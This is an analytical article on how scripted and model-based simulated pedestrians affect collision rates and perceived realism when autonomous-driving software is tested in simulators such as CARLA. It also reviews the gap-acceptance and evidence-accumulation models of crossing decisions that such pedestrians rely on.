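| Judge gaps differently with age | No, only walking speed can vary | No, only walking speed can vary |
| Follow other people across | No | No |

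## Do scripted pedestrians make a test too easy or too hard?

A script can make a test too hard or too easy. If the pedestrian walks in front of a car that any real person would have waited for, the developers record a failure they would seldom see on a street. If the pedestrian always crosses in a straight line at an even pace, a car that passes the test could still hit someone who hesitates halfway.

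The results of three recent comparisons seem to conflict on whether scripted pedestrians make a test too easy or too hard. In two of them, cars hit CARLA's AI walker more often than they hit a more human-like pedestrian. In the third, driving software with a near-perfect record on a scripted benchmark collided every 135 to 190 m once the pedestrians moved with recorded human motions.

### One crossing, two pedestrians

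The simplest of the three is the zebra-crossing experiment by Wang, Dogar and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of a test run. They compared the AI walker with COMMOTIONS, a model that simulates how a person perceives traffic, decides and moves. They tested each pedestrian with two driving systems, CARLA's built-in controller and Autoware. The car approached at 30 km/h, starting 50 to 150 m away with a TTA of 6, 10, 14 or 18 s. They ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 320 runs. Each set of 20 COMMOTIONS runs used five simulated individuals, with four runs each.

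| Measure | AI walker | COMMOTIONS |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Several, mostly at TTAs of 10 to 14 s | None |
| Gap acceptance | No clear trend, and high even at 6 s with CARLA's controller | About 10% at 6 s, rising to nearly 100% at 18 s |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s² | Over 80% of runs at 6 s with CARLA's controller | Under 20% at every TTA, and almost never with Autoware |
| PET | Widely spread, with several values under 1.5 s at a TTA of 14 s | Narrowly spread, rising with TTA, almost never under 1.5 s |

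The AI walker mostly moved in straight lines whatever the car did, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrians adjusted as they went. On this evidence, the rule-based pedestrian makes the test harder, but for the bad reason that it mostly ignores the car.

The timing of the collisions is odd, though. As in the earlier worked example, a pedestrian on a fixed path would reach the conflict point in 2.9 s. With a TTA of 10 s, the car would then still be 7 s away, and with a TTA of 6 s, about 3 s away. A fixed-path pedestrian with the same triggers would therefore have crossed safely ahead of the car in every run. If the car held a steady 30 km/h and hit the AI walker at a TTA of 10 or 14 s, something must have delayed the walker by roughly 7 or 11 s.

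The experiment is also a chapter in Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to the thesis, the AI walker heads for its destination as soon as the controller starts and pauses only while a vehicle is close by. That behaviour doesn't explain a wait of several seconds while the car is still far away.

The traffic-light rule in CARLA's source code might explain the delay, since it can make a walker at a zebra crossing wait for a light some way down the street. If this happened here, the walker stepped out because a light had changed, regardless of the car, and gap acceptance would show no clear trend with TTA. This is a conjecture, and the code may have changed since the experiment. A smaller part of the delay could come from the starting position, because the simulator can place an AI walker only at the nearest predefined navigation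 point, and each extra metre adds 0.7 s. Whatever caused the delay, these collisions can't have resulted from a bold pedestrian taking short gaps.

The COMMOTIONS pedestrian looks too careful. It starts 2 m from the kerb, so at a TTA of 6 s it can reach the kerb with about 4.5 s left. It crossed first about 10% of the time. In the two-car experiment by Tian and colleagues, 45% of people took a 4 s gap and 69% took a 5 s gap when the cars were travelling at 40 km/h. Even if the simulated pedestrian needed another second to start walking, roughly a third of Tian's participants would have crossed in the time left.

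Wang, Dogar and colleagues warn that the starting position makes their TTAs hard to compare with those from kerbside studies, but correcting for it removes only part of the difference. The model reproduces the direction of the human trend but seems to get its level wrong. Its clean safety record must therefore come partly from refusing gaps that people take.

The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wang's thesis explains that the COMMOTIONS model's developers fitted it to encounters that did not end in a crash, and that it should be expected to avoid most collisions. The thesis adds that the experiment was not meant to reproduce real crash rates. No collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%.

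Five individuals per TTA is also a small sample. In a later search through 100 simulated individuals, the team found only eight whose PET with CARLA's car ever fell below 1.5 s. If about 8% of the simulated population behaves this way, a random draw of five would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The experiment used only one crossing, with one pedestrian and one car on a straight road.

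### Traffic that won't stop for anyone

Wang, Ebel and colleagues, a different team whose first author is also named Wang, compared pedestrians in much busier conditions. They filled a CARLA town with 35 to 45 vehicles, with target speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, and gave a pedestrian 60 s to cross at a randomly chosen crosswalk. The roads had either two or four lanes. They compared the AI walker with a pedestrian trained by reinforcement learning, which learned to cross by trial and error, earning rewards for getting across and losing them for being hit.

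Cars hit the AI walker in 23.3% of 2,000 runs and the learned pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000. With samples of that size, chance can't explain the difference. The learned pedestrian got across in 82.3% of runs and was still waiting or partway across at the end of the minute in the other 10.2%. The AI walker was hit more often and also failed to cross in time more often, so it misses safe chances to cross as well as stepping out when it should wait.

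The 6 m check at the kerb can produce both mistakes, because it ignores a car's speed and lets a stationary car hold the walker back for up to 60 s. It can treat the road as clear when a car travelling at 50 km/h is less than half a second away. On a four-lane road about 14 m wide, it cannot detect cars in the two far lanes, where the walker will be five to ten seconds later, and CARLA's code does not repeat the check between lanes.

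The AI walker even had one advantage because it waits for traffic lights, while the learned pedestrian has no information about them and can respond only to the movement of the cars.

The vehicles in this study were CARLA's ordinary background traffic, not a self-driving system under test. The researchers had switched off yielding to pedestrians so that the learned pedestrian could not come to rely on it, and they say they compared it with the AI walker in the same environment. Cars slowed for lights, queues and one another, but not for the person on the crosswalk. The 23.3% therefore measures how often the AI walker collided with cars that would not yield to it, not the failure rate of any driving software. A car that did yield might have avoided most of those collisions.

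The learned pedestrian also had an advantage because it had trained in the town where the comparison took place. On a new map, cars hit it in 9.5% of runs, which fell to 8.2% after some further training there. The researchers report no AI walker results for the second map. Still, if the advantage were two percentage points, most of the difference between the learned pedestrian and the AI walker would remain.

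A bigger problem is that a 7.5% collision rate is far above the real-world rate. Someone who made four such crossings a day would be hit about twice a week. Wang, Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is higher than in real life, but they also call their model much closer to human data than the AI walker, without giving a human figure. Their model is closer only in that the AI walker would be hit six or seven times a week.

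Part of the explanation is that the traffic never yields. Another part is probably the reward, which gives the pedestrian 40 points for reaching the other side and takes away 120 for being hit. Leaving aside the smaller rewards and penalties, the pedestrian raises its expected score by crossing whenever the risk of being hit is under 25%, so it can gain by taking risks that no sane person would take when crossing a road.

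Wang, Ebel and colleagues warn that simulators with scripted pedestrians "may underestimate interaction risks", despite a threefold difference in the opposite direction. They argue that scripts don't expose a car to hesitation, tentative steps into the road, retreat and sudden changes of pace. This claim is about how well driving software copes with a pedestrian. Their experiment didn't include such software, but the third comparison did.

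### Recorded people who ignore cars

In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) replaced scripted walking with recordings of real people. They began with about 30,000 clips of everyday movement from motion-capture collections and videos. After a keyword search of the written descriptions for walking and similar movements, they kept 5,108 clips, which they narrowed to 4,730 with a visual check. They reconstructed each person's path over the ground and transferred the joint movements to CARLA's pedestrian skeleton. They then sorted the clips into not crossing, attempting to cross and crossing, based on how far the person moves forward.

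The benchmark has 110 routes in 12 kinds of weather. Every scenario contains 30 vehicles, 20 of the recorded pedestrians and 10 more in the background. A pedestrian stands near the route, gesturing or shifting about, until a trigger starts the main clip. The trigger usually depends on the car's distance and direction.

Ramesh and colleagues tested three driving agents, which are neural networks that use sensor data to drive. InterFuser combines detection, prediction and planning in one system, TransFuser fuses camera images with laser scans, and BEVDriver uses a large language model to plan the car's path from a bird's-eye view. The researchers report that all three had previously recorded zero or nearly zero collisions per kilometre on the CARLA Leaderboard, the public ranking of driving software. To find out what was going wrong on the new benchmark, they ran InterFuser with only idle pedestrians,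 and then with only pedestrians crossing from the left.

| Agent and pedestrians | Collisions per km | Estimated risk of serious injury | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, full benchmark | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% |
| TransFuser, full benchmark | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% |
| BEVDriver, full benchmark | 7.19 | 12.35% | Not calculated |
| InterFuser, everyone idle | 0.16 | 8.40% | 63.9% |
| InterFuser, everyone crossing from the left | 8.35 | 12.19% | 9% |

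These results appear to show that scripted tests are far too easy. Ramesh and colleagues interpret them as evidence of weaknesses that scripted benchmarks had hidden.

But the recorded pedestrians do not avoid moving cars. The software checks each pedestrian's path for walls, parked vehicles and other static objects and steers the pedestrian around them, while collisions with moving vehicles are, in the researchers' words, "permitted and logged". Most of the original clips come from general collections of human activity, so the people in them were not reacting to approaching cars either. The simulated pedestrians have a human gait but are still scripted. A recording sets their path and speed, a trigger sets when they cross, and nobody judges whether the gap in traffic is long enough.

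Proximity triggers alone could account for a large share of the collisions, because they set the pedestrian in motion when the car is near. A person who has waited at the kerb until a car is close would normally let it pass. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, only about one person in twenty crossed when the gap was 2 s. Whether a good driver could have stopped in time depends on how far away the car is when the pedestrian starts to move, and the published results do not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

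The injury figures hint at what kind of collisions they were. The researchers estimate the chance of a serious injury from the speed of impact v, in metres per second:

P(serious injury) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v))

If the reported risks are averages over all collisions, they correspond to impacts at about 13 km/h for InterFuser and 16 km/h for TransFuser. These low speeds are equally consistent with a car that braked too late and with a pedestrian who walked into the side of a car that had almost stopped. The formula also gives a 4% risk at a speed of zero, so even a harmless bump adds to the total.

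The comparison also lacks a proper control, because Ramesh and colleagues did not run ordinary scripted pedestrians on the same routes with the same triggers. The Leaderboard differs from their benchmark in more than the way people move. In the run with idle pedestrians, collisions fell to 0.16 per km, about a thirtieth of the rate in the full benchmark, so the main cause must be people entering the road, not the routes, the weather or the other traffic. Only a run with straight-line walkers starting from the same places at the same moments would show whether the recorded human gait matters.

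InterFuser's braking counted as "needless" when no pedestrian crossed. The 33% is a share of its braking, not of its encounters with people. Some of this "needless" braking was surely sensible, because the benchmark includes people who attempt to cross and then don't, and a careful human driver slows down for them.

The measure also depends heavily on the mix of pedestrians. When everyone crosses, there is little opportunity for a false alarm. The low 9% in the left-side run may reflect this rather than the researchers' suggested explanation, that the car rarely braked in advance. When everyone is idle, braking for a pedestrian is always a false alarm. The example they show from the idle run is still a real fault, since InterFuser stood still for 12 s in front of someone who wasn't going to cross.

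### Who was supposed to prevent the collision?

The three results stop looking contradictory when one asks who, in each simulation, was able to prevent a collision. Three things have to go wrong. The car and the pedestrian have to be on course to meet, the car has to fail to avoid the pedestrian, and the pedestrian has to fail to avoid the car. In reality both react at once, but as a simplification:

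P(collision) = P(on course to meet) × P(car fails) × P(pedestrian fails)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. People keep the first probability low by choosing their gaps in traffic, and the last one low by stopping, running or stepping back. With a fixed-path script, the tester's trigger sets the first probability, and the last is 1 because the pedestrian takes no evasive action.

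| Experiment | Does the car try to avoid the pedestrian? | Does the pedestrian try to avoid a moving car? |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing, AI walker | Yes, though CARLA's controller only makes emergency stops | Barely |
| Zebra crossing, COMMOTIONS | The same | Yes |
| Busy town, AI walker | No | Barely |
| Busy town, learned pedestrian | No | Yes |
| HABIT | Yes, badly | No |

In the first two comparisons, the AI walker does little to avoid being hit, while the other pedestrian tries to avoid it. The cars give little or no help, so the AI walker was bound to do worse. HABIT compares an old set of scripts with a new set that is harder for the car to handle. None of its pedestrians try to avoid being hit, so it cannot show what happens when a pedestrian who does replaces a scripted one.

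Both errors can occur in the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-chosen trigger puts the car on course to hit a scripted pedestrian in every run, and the car fails to avoid the pedestrian 2% of the time. The pedestrian never dodges, so 2% of runs end in a collision. A human-like pedestrian is on a collision course in only 5% of runs and gets out of the way in half of those, but also hesitates, which doubles the software's failure rate to 4%. Collisions fall to 0.1% of runs. Measured by collisions per run, the scripted test is twenty times harder, but it doesn't show that the software is twice as likely to fail when a pedestrian hesitates.

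Nobody has measured these quantities separately for a real driving system, but the example shows why a collision rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a script is too easy or too hard. The rate depends on the car's skill, the pedestrian's efforts to avoid being hit, and the tester's choice of trigger.

### Four causes, unequally supported

Of the possible causes, the pedestrian's failure to respond to the car is the best supported. In the busy town, the cars gave way to neither pedestrian, so the threefold difference in collisions must come from how the pedestrians behaved. Testing a hybrid pedestrian could separate the effect of choosing better gaps from the effect of escaping after a bad choice. The hybrid would choose when to go as the learned pedestrian does, then walk straight across at a fixed speed. Neither of the first two teams tried this.

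Trigger timing may matter just as much, and it can make a test either too easy or too hard. A pedestrian on a fixed path would have been harmless at all four TTAs in the zebra-crossing experiment, but not at the 3 s used in the earlier worked example. A statement such as "scripted pedestrians make tests too hard" therefore means very little without the trigger timing.

The main evidence that scripts hide faults because their pedestrians move in too few ways is HABIT's left-side run. InterFuser kept predicting that people would walk from right to left when they were walking from left to right, so it braked late. Ramesh and colleagues blame an imbalance in its training data. The average distance between predicted and actual positions was 2.19 in the left-side run, up from 1.64 in the full benchmark. The comparison is not quite fair, because everyone in the left-side run was trying to cross,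 which gave the car more people to hit, and there was no matching run from the right. The wrong predictions are still convincing evidence of a fault, and a benchmark whose pedestrians usually come from one side could easily miss it.

But finding this fault did not require recorded human motion. A straight-line script starting on the other pavement might also have revealed it. The same goes for the idle pedestrians, since any script can leave someone standing at the kerb. Both faults are evidence for more varied tests, but they don't yet show that the variety has to come from realistic people. HABIT's own checks of realism don't show this either. In those checks, image-recognition software trained on photographs detected the pedestrians and located their joints about as well as it does for real people. This is evidence that the pedestrians look realistic, but the checks don't cover whether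 they cross when real people would.

Finally, the driving was poor in all three experiments. Wang, Dogar and colleagues note that CARLA's controller does not actively yield, and they list the lack of commercial driving systems as a limitation. The cars in the busy town were designed to ignore pedestrians. The agents in HABIT were research systems that collided with something several times per kilometre. Poor driving magnifies the differences between simulated pedestrians, because when the car fails, whether there is a collision depends on whether the pedestrian gets out of the way.

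With better driving software, the type of pedestrian might barely affect the number of collisions. A car that slows for anyone near a crosswalk would rarely hit even the AI walker. Replacing that walker with a human-like pedestrian would mainly change how often and how hard the car braked, and how long it waited for someone who wasn't going to cross.

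## Do people find these simulated tests realistic?

Collision counts record what happened between a car and a simulated pedestrian, but not whether a person would have behaved as the pedestrian did. An easy check is to show people the encounter and ask how real it looks. Their answers measure perceived realism, which can be high when behavioural validity is low, or the reverse. Behavioural validity is how closely the simulated pedestrian's decisions and movements match those measured in people.

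People generally find simulated driving tests fairly realistic, mostly because of the scenery and the feeling of sitting in a car. They find encounters between cars and pedestrians much less realistic when these run on CARLA's default controllers. In the most direct comparison, raters scored those encounters about 1.6 points lower on a five-point scale than real encounters replayed in the same simulator.

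### Riding along in a test

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people how safe and how realistic simulated tests seemed. Their software, SDC-Alabaster, runs automatically generated tests in two simulators and shows them on a screen or in a virtual-reality headset. The simulators are BeamNG.tech, which calculates how a car bends and breaks in a crash, and CARLA, which treats cars as rigid objects.

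Participants first watched the car from outside on an ordinary screen, then put on the headset and watched from outside again, and finally from the driver's seat. Each view had a warm-up run, a run on a clear road and a run with obstacles. They did all of this in BeamNG.tech and then in CARLA, and rated every run except the warm-ups from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In some extra CARLA runs, they could change the car's speed with a keyboard but not steer.

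The researchers compared these ratings with a common test oracle, lane departure, also called the out-of-bound metric. A test fails if the car leaves its lane and passes if it doesn't. Birchler and colleagues give two examples of failures this rule can miss. In BeamNG.tech, a car ignored a speed bump at 50 km/h and headed for solid posts, and in CARLA, a car drove through a red light. Both passed because they stayed in their lanes, and a car that ran over a pedestrian could pass for the same reason.

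People's feelings of safety broadly followed the rule. A randomly chosen rating of a passing test is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a failing test 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Birchler and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Jahangirova and colleagues, in which people's opinions of the driving correlated with measures of the car's position in its lane.

Obstacles affected how safe people felt only when the car left the lane. When it stayed in the lane, people felt about as safe with obstacles as without them (p = 0.06). When it left, they felt much less safe if there were obstacles (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), and the run without obstacles had the higher rating in 71% of random pairs. This distinction is sensible because swerving onto empty grass is less dangerous than swerving into a post, and one participant gave that reason for not calling a run "very unsafe".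 The lane rule ignores the distinction and counts both runs as failures.

This finding is less certain than the tiny p-value suggests, because the statistical test treats each person's 15 safety ratings as if they came from different people. The run with obstacles also always followed the run without them, so some of the change could come from the order. Still, a 71% share is large enough that the finding probably holds.

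The evidence that control over the car makes people feel safer is weaker. Birchler and colleagues report that people felt safer when they could change the car's speed (p = 0.013). The run with control had the higher rating in 60% of random pairs. *Safety Perception in Virtual Reality Testing of Self-Driving Cars* (Kombarabettu Mohammed, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the same project, from 2022, with 41 participants. The thesis draws the same conclusion, but its own table shows a lower average rating with control (1.68) than without (2.20), on a scale from 0 to 4.

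The project also made a cleaner comparison between a group that could control the speed during a staged crash and a group that could not. Their average ratings were 0.76 and 0.50, respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.60). Several participants complained that the car responded late to the keyboard or that the control made no difference. If control does make people feel safer, two people could rate the same simulated drive differently because only one of them had a keyboard.

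### What made the tests seem real

After using each simulator, participants rated its realism and explained their rating. Birchler and colleagues sorted these 100 explanations into seven categories, placing some in more than one.

| What the comment was about | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the scenery, weather, cars and other objects | 32 | 14 |
| Physics of movement and crashes | 16 | 11 |
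| Shape and surface of the road | 9 | 5 |
| Placement, scale and number of things in the traffic scene | 11 | 14 |
| Traffic rules and common sense | 4 | 6 |
| Feeling of being there | 16 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **88** | **53** |

Overall, 62% of the comments were positive. Apart from "other", which had a single comment, only two categories had more negative comments than positive ones: the placement of things in traffic, and traffic rules and common sense. These are also the categories closest to how road users behave. Together they have 15 positive comments and 20 negative ones, compared with 73 and 33 for everything else. The numbers are small, but people seem to have been happier with how the simulated world looked than with what happened in it.

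Some of the criticism concerned the car under test. Kombarabettu Mohammed reports that the car in CARLA ignored stop signs and, for most participants, drove onto a roundabout. A tester would want to know about both faults because they are in the driving software. But a participant asked about realism has no reason to separate the car's driving from the simulation of the street, so these faults can lower the realism score of a good simulation.

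Ratings also varied with age, with participants aged 18 to 30 rating the tests 17% more realistic than older participants did. Of the 50 participants, 37 came from computer science and all but four were 35 or younger, so an older or less technical group might have rated the tests less realistic.

Birchler and colleagues did not compare pedestrian models, and none of their categories is specifically about pedestrians. According to Kombarabettu Mohammed's thesis, the obstacles in BeamNG.tech were all stationary (trees, speed bumps and roadside posts), while CARLA also had other vehicles and pedestrians. The 41 participants rated CARLA more realistic, with an average of 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.36 for BeamNG.tech, although another table in the thesis gives both simulators 3.75.

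Some participants mentioned people on the street when explaining why CARLA seemed real, and one complained that BeamNG.tech had "no other cars or people around". Pedestrians may therefore make a scene seem more realistic just by being there, however they behave. But CARLA also had a city map, changing weather and a full 360-degree view in the headset, so we can't tell from the study how much the pedestrians contributed.

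Kombarabettu Mohammed lists among the main findings that failing tests seemed less realistic than passing ones, but acknowledges that the data provide no statistical support for this. If this were true, selecting tests by their realism ratings would be a problem, because discarding the least realistic tests would remove many of those that reveal faults. However, participants rated realism once per simulator, not once per test, so the difference could mean only that the less realistic simulator produced more failures.

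### Watching cars and pedestrians from above

The most direct evidence on pedestrians comes from Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*. They trained a model to control both the car and the pedestrian in a near miss, first on recorded encounters and then in CARLA. To find out whether the results looked human, they ran what they call a Turing test.

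The researchers chose four dangerous encounters and made three videos of each. One used CARLA's default controllers to move the car and the pedestrian, one used the new model, and one replayed the recorded movements of a real driver and a real pedestrian. All twelve videos used CARLA's graphics and a bird's-eye view, so raters couldn't spot the real encounters by their scenery. This tests movement better than asking people to rate a whole simulator.

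The 51 raters all had a background in transport engineering or a related field. They watched the unlabelled videos in random order and rated how realistic each interaction was, from 1 (very unrealistic) to 5 (very realistic). The four CARLA videos averaged between 2.29 and 2.57, and the model's four videos averaged between 3.96 and 4.08. The table shows the average differences for the 44 raters the researchers kept in the analysis.

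| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's default controllers minus real encounters | −1.63 | −2.00 to −1.27 |
| CARLA's default controllers minus the model | −1.62 | −1.97 to −1.27 |
| The model minus real encounters | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.16 |

Pu and colleagues had decided to treat two kinds of video as equivalent if their average scores differed by less than half a point, and the model's videos easily met that standard. They write that the real encounters scored highest, but only one of them did, with an average of 4.37. For the overall averages to be so close, the other three real encounters must have averaged about 3.9, which is no better than the model's lowest-scoring video.

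The researchers excluded seven raters, one who had given very low and erratic scores and six who had given high scores to nearly everything. Removing people who see no difference between the videos makes the average difference larger. But the exclusions don't explain the result, because the gap across all 51 raters would still be about 1.4 points even if all seven had rated CARLA's videos as highly as the real ones.

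The claim that the model's encounters were indistinguishable from real ones goes too far, because nobody asked the raters to tell them apart. In a Turing test, a judge tries to work out which of two parties is the machine. These raters scored each video, and two videos can get the same score while looking quite different. For example, a rater might give a 4 to both a model pedestrian who seems suspiciously smooth and a real one who seems oddly hesitant.

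There were also only four videos of each kind, while the dataset the researchers generated with the model contains 198,157 encounters. With 44 raters, the scores are reasonably precise for those videos but a much less certain guide to the rest of the dataset.

### Was it the pedestrian or the car?

CARLA's default videos differed from the others in both the pedestrian and the car, so their low scores can't be attributed to the pedestrians alone. Pu and colleagues blame the car. CARLA's traffic controller brakes at fixed distances, which makes cars react late or stop too abruptly, and the researchers think raters recognised this as artificial.

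The default pedestrians had problems too. They stopped or held back for the car in fewer than 20% of encounters, at every combination of car speed and distance. The new model's pedestrians did so in over 60% of encounters when a car was within 5 m and moving faster than 2.5 m/s. The ratings show that CARLA's default encounters look wrong, but not whether the car or the pedestrian is the cause. Two more sets of videos would have separated the causes, one pairing the default car with the model's pedestrian and the other pairing the model's car with the default pedestrian.

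The videos also didn't show pedestrians deciding when to step off the kerb, which is the most important decision in many tests. The encounters all involved cars turning right at junctions, and the researchers programmed the pedestrians to keep heading for the other side of the street so that they would meet the turning cars. The model took over only when a collision was less than 5 s away. Raters therefore judged how a driver and a pedestrian avoid each other once they are already in conflict. A model could do that convincingly and still be wrong about which gaps in traffic people accept.

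The speeds were also low. In their analysis of conflicts, Pu and colleagues grouped encounters by the car's initial speed, up to 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. A pedestrian who looks natural in front of a slowly turning car might not look natural or behave realistically in front of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a straight road.

### An earlier survey about real people in headsets

An older viewer survey, reported in *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Weng, Mukoya and colleagues, 2023), examined whether real people wearing a virtual reality headset walk as they would on a street, since virtual reality can be a safe source of data on dangerous crossings. In the survey, 290 people saw pedestrians' paths, some from the headset and some from real streets. Each person answered three questions by choosing which path looked more realistic.

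A forced choice like this is closer to a Turing test than a rating is. A viewer who can't tell the headset path from the real one will choose the headset path about half the time, and a viewer who can will choose it less often. Weng and colleagues concluded that the headset data were mostly indistinguishable from the real data.

The people wearing the headsets were a little less convinced. In a separate part of the study, 62 participants crossed a two-way street away from any crosswalk, walked alongside traffic and used a crosswalk at a junction with stop signs. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how closely their behaviour and experience resembled real life at 5.3 on average.

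The survey did not include scripted pedestrians, so it doesn't show whether viewers would have noticed them. It also showed each person only as a path on the ground, so viewers couldn't judge how anyone's legs moved. Weng and colleagues criticise CARLA's pedestrians for their mechanical gait, which comes from a mathematical formula. The bird's-eye videos by Pu and colleagues would also have hidden much of a pedestrian's gait. Viewers might give the same pedestrian lower scores if they saw it up close from the driver's seat.

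### Looking real and still getting the odds wrong

Viewers are good at noticing strange movement, such as a pedestrian who slides along the ground, walks into a parked car or keeps strolling while a car heads towards them. But viewers can't judge gap acceptance from a single video, because it is the probability that a pedestrian will cross in a given gap in traffic.

In the two-car experiment by Tian and colleagues, about a quarter of people crossed in a 3 s gap. Suppose a simulated pedestrian crosses in such gaps 35% of the time. The car under test would then meet 40% more people stepping out in front of it at that gap than it should, but every video would look fine, because some real people cross in a 3 s gap and others wait. Even a tester who knew the true rate was 25%, and who counted crossings instead of judging by eye, would need more than 150 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting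 the error at the usual 5% significance level, and those runs would cover only one gap length and one car speed.

The reasons for a pedestrian's behaviour are just as hard to see. When CARLA's AI walker waits at the kerb for a distant traffic light, it could easily look like a person hesitating before crossing. The difference becomes obvious only over many runs, when a viewer can see that the length of the pause doesn't depend on the approaching car.

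Recorded human movement could make the mismatch worse. Viewers who saw one of HABIT's motion-recorded pedestrians walking along a pavement would probably rate it as very realistic. That rating wouldn't be a reason to trust the benchmark's collision rate, because these pedestrians don't avoid moving cars.

Viewers can also mistake real behaviour for unrealistic behaviour. Some people do cross in a 2 s gap or step back when they meet a vehicle, but a viewer who has rarely seen this may call it unrealistic. If a developer then removes it from the test, the simulated pedestrians will look more normal, but the car won't be tested on the behaviour it is most likely to handle badly.

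To check behavioural validity, a researcher has to count what simulated pedestrians do under known conditions and compare the counts with data from people. Pu and colleagues also did some of this, comparing their simulation with recordings from real junctions to see how often pedestrians gave way at different walking speeds and distances from the car. In both, pedestrians moving at 0.5 m/s or less gave way more than 80% of the time when the car was 3 to 5 m away, while those walking faster than 1.5 m/s with the car more than 13 m away gave way less than 20% of the time.

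This comparison is more informative about the pedestrian's decisions than the video ratings are, but it isn't a very hard test because the recordings came from the same dataset that the researchers had used to train the model. The match therefore doesn't show that the model would behave like people at a junction outside that dataset. The comparison also covers giving way during a conflict, and again leaves out the choice of when to leave the kerb.

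Viewers could help with that choice if researchers stopped the video while the pedestrian was still on the kerb and asked them whether they would cross, instead of showing the whole encounter and asking whether it looked real. Researchers could then compare the share who said yes at each gap with the simulated pedestrian's crossing rate. This would at least measure the decision to cross, which a realism score leaves out. Petzoldt used much the same method with students.

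## How do models based on perception and decision-making work?

The simplest model of a crossing decision needs no human data beyond the share of people who accept each size of gap in traffic. More detailed models also simulate how a pedestrian sees a car, guesses whether it will give way, weighs up the options and starts to move. These models can produce hesitation or a change of mind without a separate rule for each. But their designers have to make more assumptions, many of which are hard to check against how people behave.

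### A probability for each gap

The logit model turns the circumstances of a gap into a score, U, and the score into a probability. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, use this version:

U = β₀ + β₁ × TTA + β₂ × waiting time

P(pedestrian goes first) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U))

Researchers fit the β values to people's recorded decisions, here with one β₀ for zebra crossings and another for unmarked ones. Without the waiting-time term, the model is the logistic curve that researchers fit to accepted gaps in laboratory studies. Each extra second of TTA multiplies the odds of crossing by e^β₁. In the meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues, that factor was 7.22, which corresponds to a β₁ of about 2.

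Running this model takes almost no computation. The simulator calculates P for the next gap, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and sends the pedestrian across if the number is below P. It must draw only once per gap. If it draws ten times a second, then within two seconds 64% of simulated pedestrians will take a gap that only 5% of people would take.

Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, point out that logit models don't describe when a person sets off or how people respond to a yielding car. Timing matters in a test. In the earlier worked example, the pedestrian who set off with the car 4 s away got clear by half a second, so half a second of hesitation would have used up the whole margin. Tian and colleagues include timing in their model for continuous traffic by linking the moment of setting off to the same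 visual cue that governs the decision to cross.

### Evidence that builds up

Evidence accumulation models treat the decision and its timing as a single process. They assume that a pedestrian's impression of the traffic is noisy and that the evidence for crossing rises and falls from moment to moment. The pedestrian adds up this evidence over time and sets off when the total reaches a threshold. The total reaches the threshold quickly when the gap is obviously long, but when the gap is borderline it may take a while, or may not reach the threshold before the car arrives.

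In the version by Pekkanen and colleagues, the total evidence A changes as follows:

dA/dt = s(t) − αA + noise

Here s(t) is the incoming evidence, which is positive when the gap looks long enough and negative when it doesn't, and αA makes old evidence fade. The incoming evidence depends on an adjusted TTA. With the values that the researchers fitted to their first experiment, the adjustment is:

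adjusted TTA = TTA + 0.75 × (distance ÷ 50 km/h − TTA) + 0.59 × (rate of change of TTA + 1)

Evidence builds in favour of crossing while this figure is above 1.64 s.

The first bracket makes the judgment depend less on time and more on distance. It uses the time that a car would take to cover the distance at 50 km/h, the speed a pedestrian is assumed to expect. A car with a TTA of 4.6 s counts as 4.6 s away if it is travelling at 50 km/h, but as only 2.9 s away at 25 km/h, because it is half as far off. The evidence starts to favour not crossing when the true TTA falls to 2.6 s for the slower car and 1.6 s for the faster one. This is how the model reproduces people's greater willingness to cross in front of faster cars at the same TTA.

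The last bracket accounts for braking. It is zero when the car's speed is constant, and adds about 0.3 s when the car is braking to stop exactly at the pedestrian, because TTA then falls half as fast as it does at constant speed. This is in addition to the increase in TTA from the car's lower speed.

In the first experiment, 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets pressed a button to cross a zebra crossing. Their crossing times had two peaks, one well before the car arrived and one after it had passed or nearly stopped, and the model reproduced both. Its average crossing times were off by about 0.22 s for cars at constant speed and 0.47 s for braking cars.

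Pekkanen and colleagues then applied the model to 40 people walking in a room-sized simulator. They re-estimated only one of the original values, and the model's errors were similar. In some trials the car flashed its headlights as it began to brake, which had the same effect in the model as an extra 0.94 s of TTA. Few crossing models include social signals like this.

The researchers fitted a single set of values to everyone. If a tester put this model in a simulator, every pedestrian would behave like the same average person, and runs would differ only through noise. The tester could not find out whether the car has trouble with unusually bold or slow people.

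Whether pedestrians accumulate evidence at all is also unsettled. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. Seven compared accumulation with a fixed threshold on what the person perceives at that moment. Five favoured accumulation, but all five were about driving. The only one about pedestrians favoured a threshold model, although its accumulation model was at a disadvantage because it used values from older data. Bontje and colleagues add that most of the models rely on how vehicles move and look, although people probably use social cues too.

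### Who goes first?

A logit or accumulation model takes the car's behavior as given and predicts only how the pedestrian responds. But a driver may slow down because a pedestrian looks ready to step out, and the pedestrian may then step out because the car is slowing. Game theory describes choices that depend on each other in this way.

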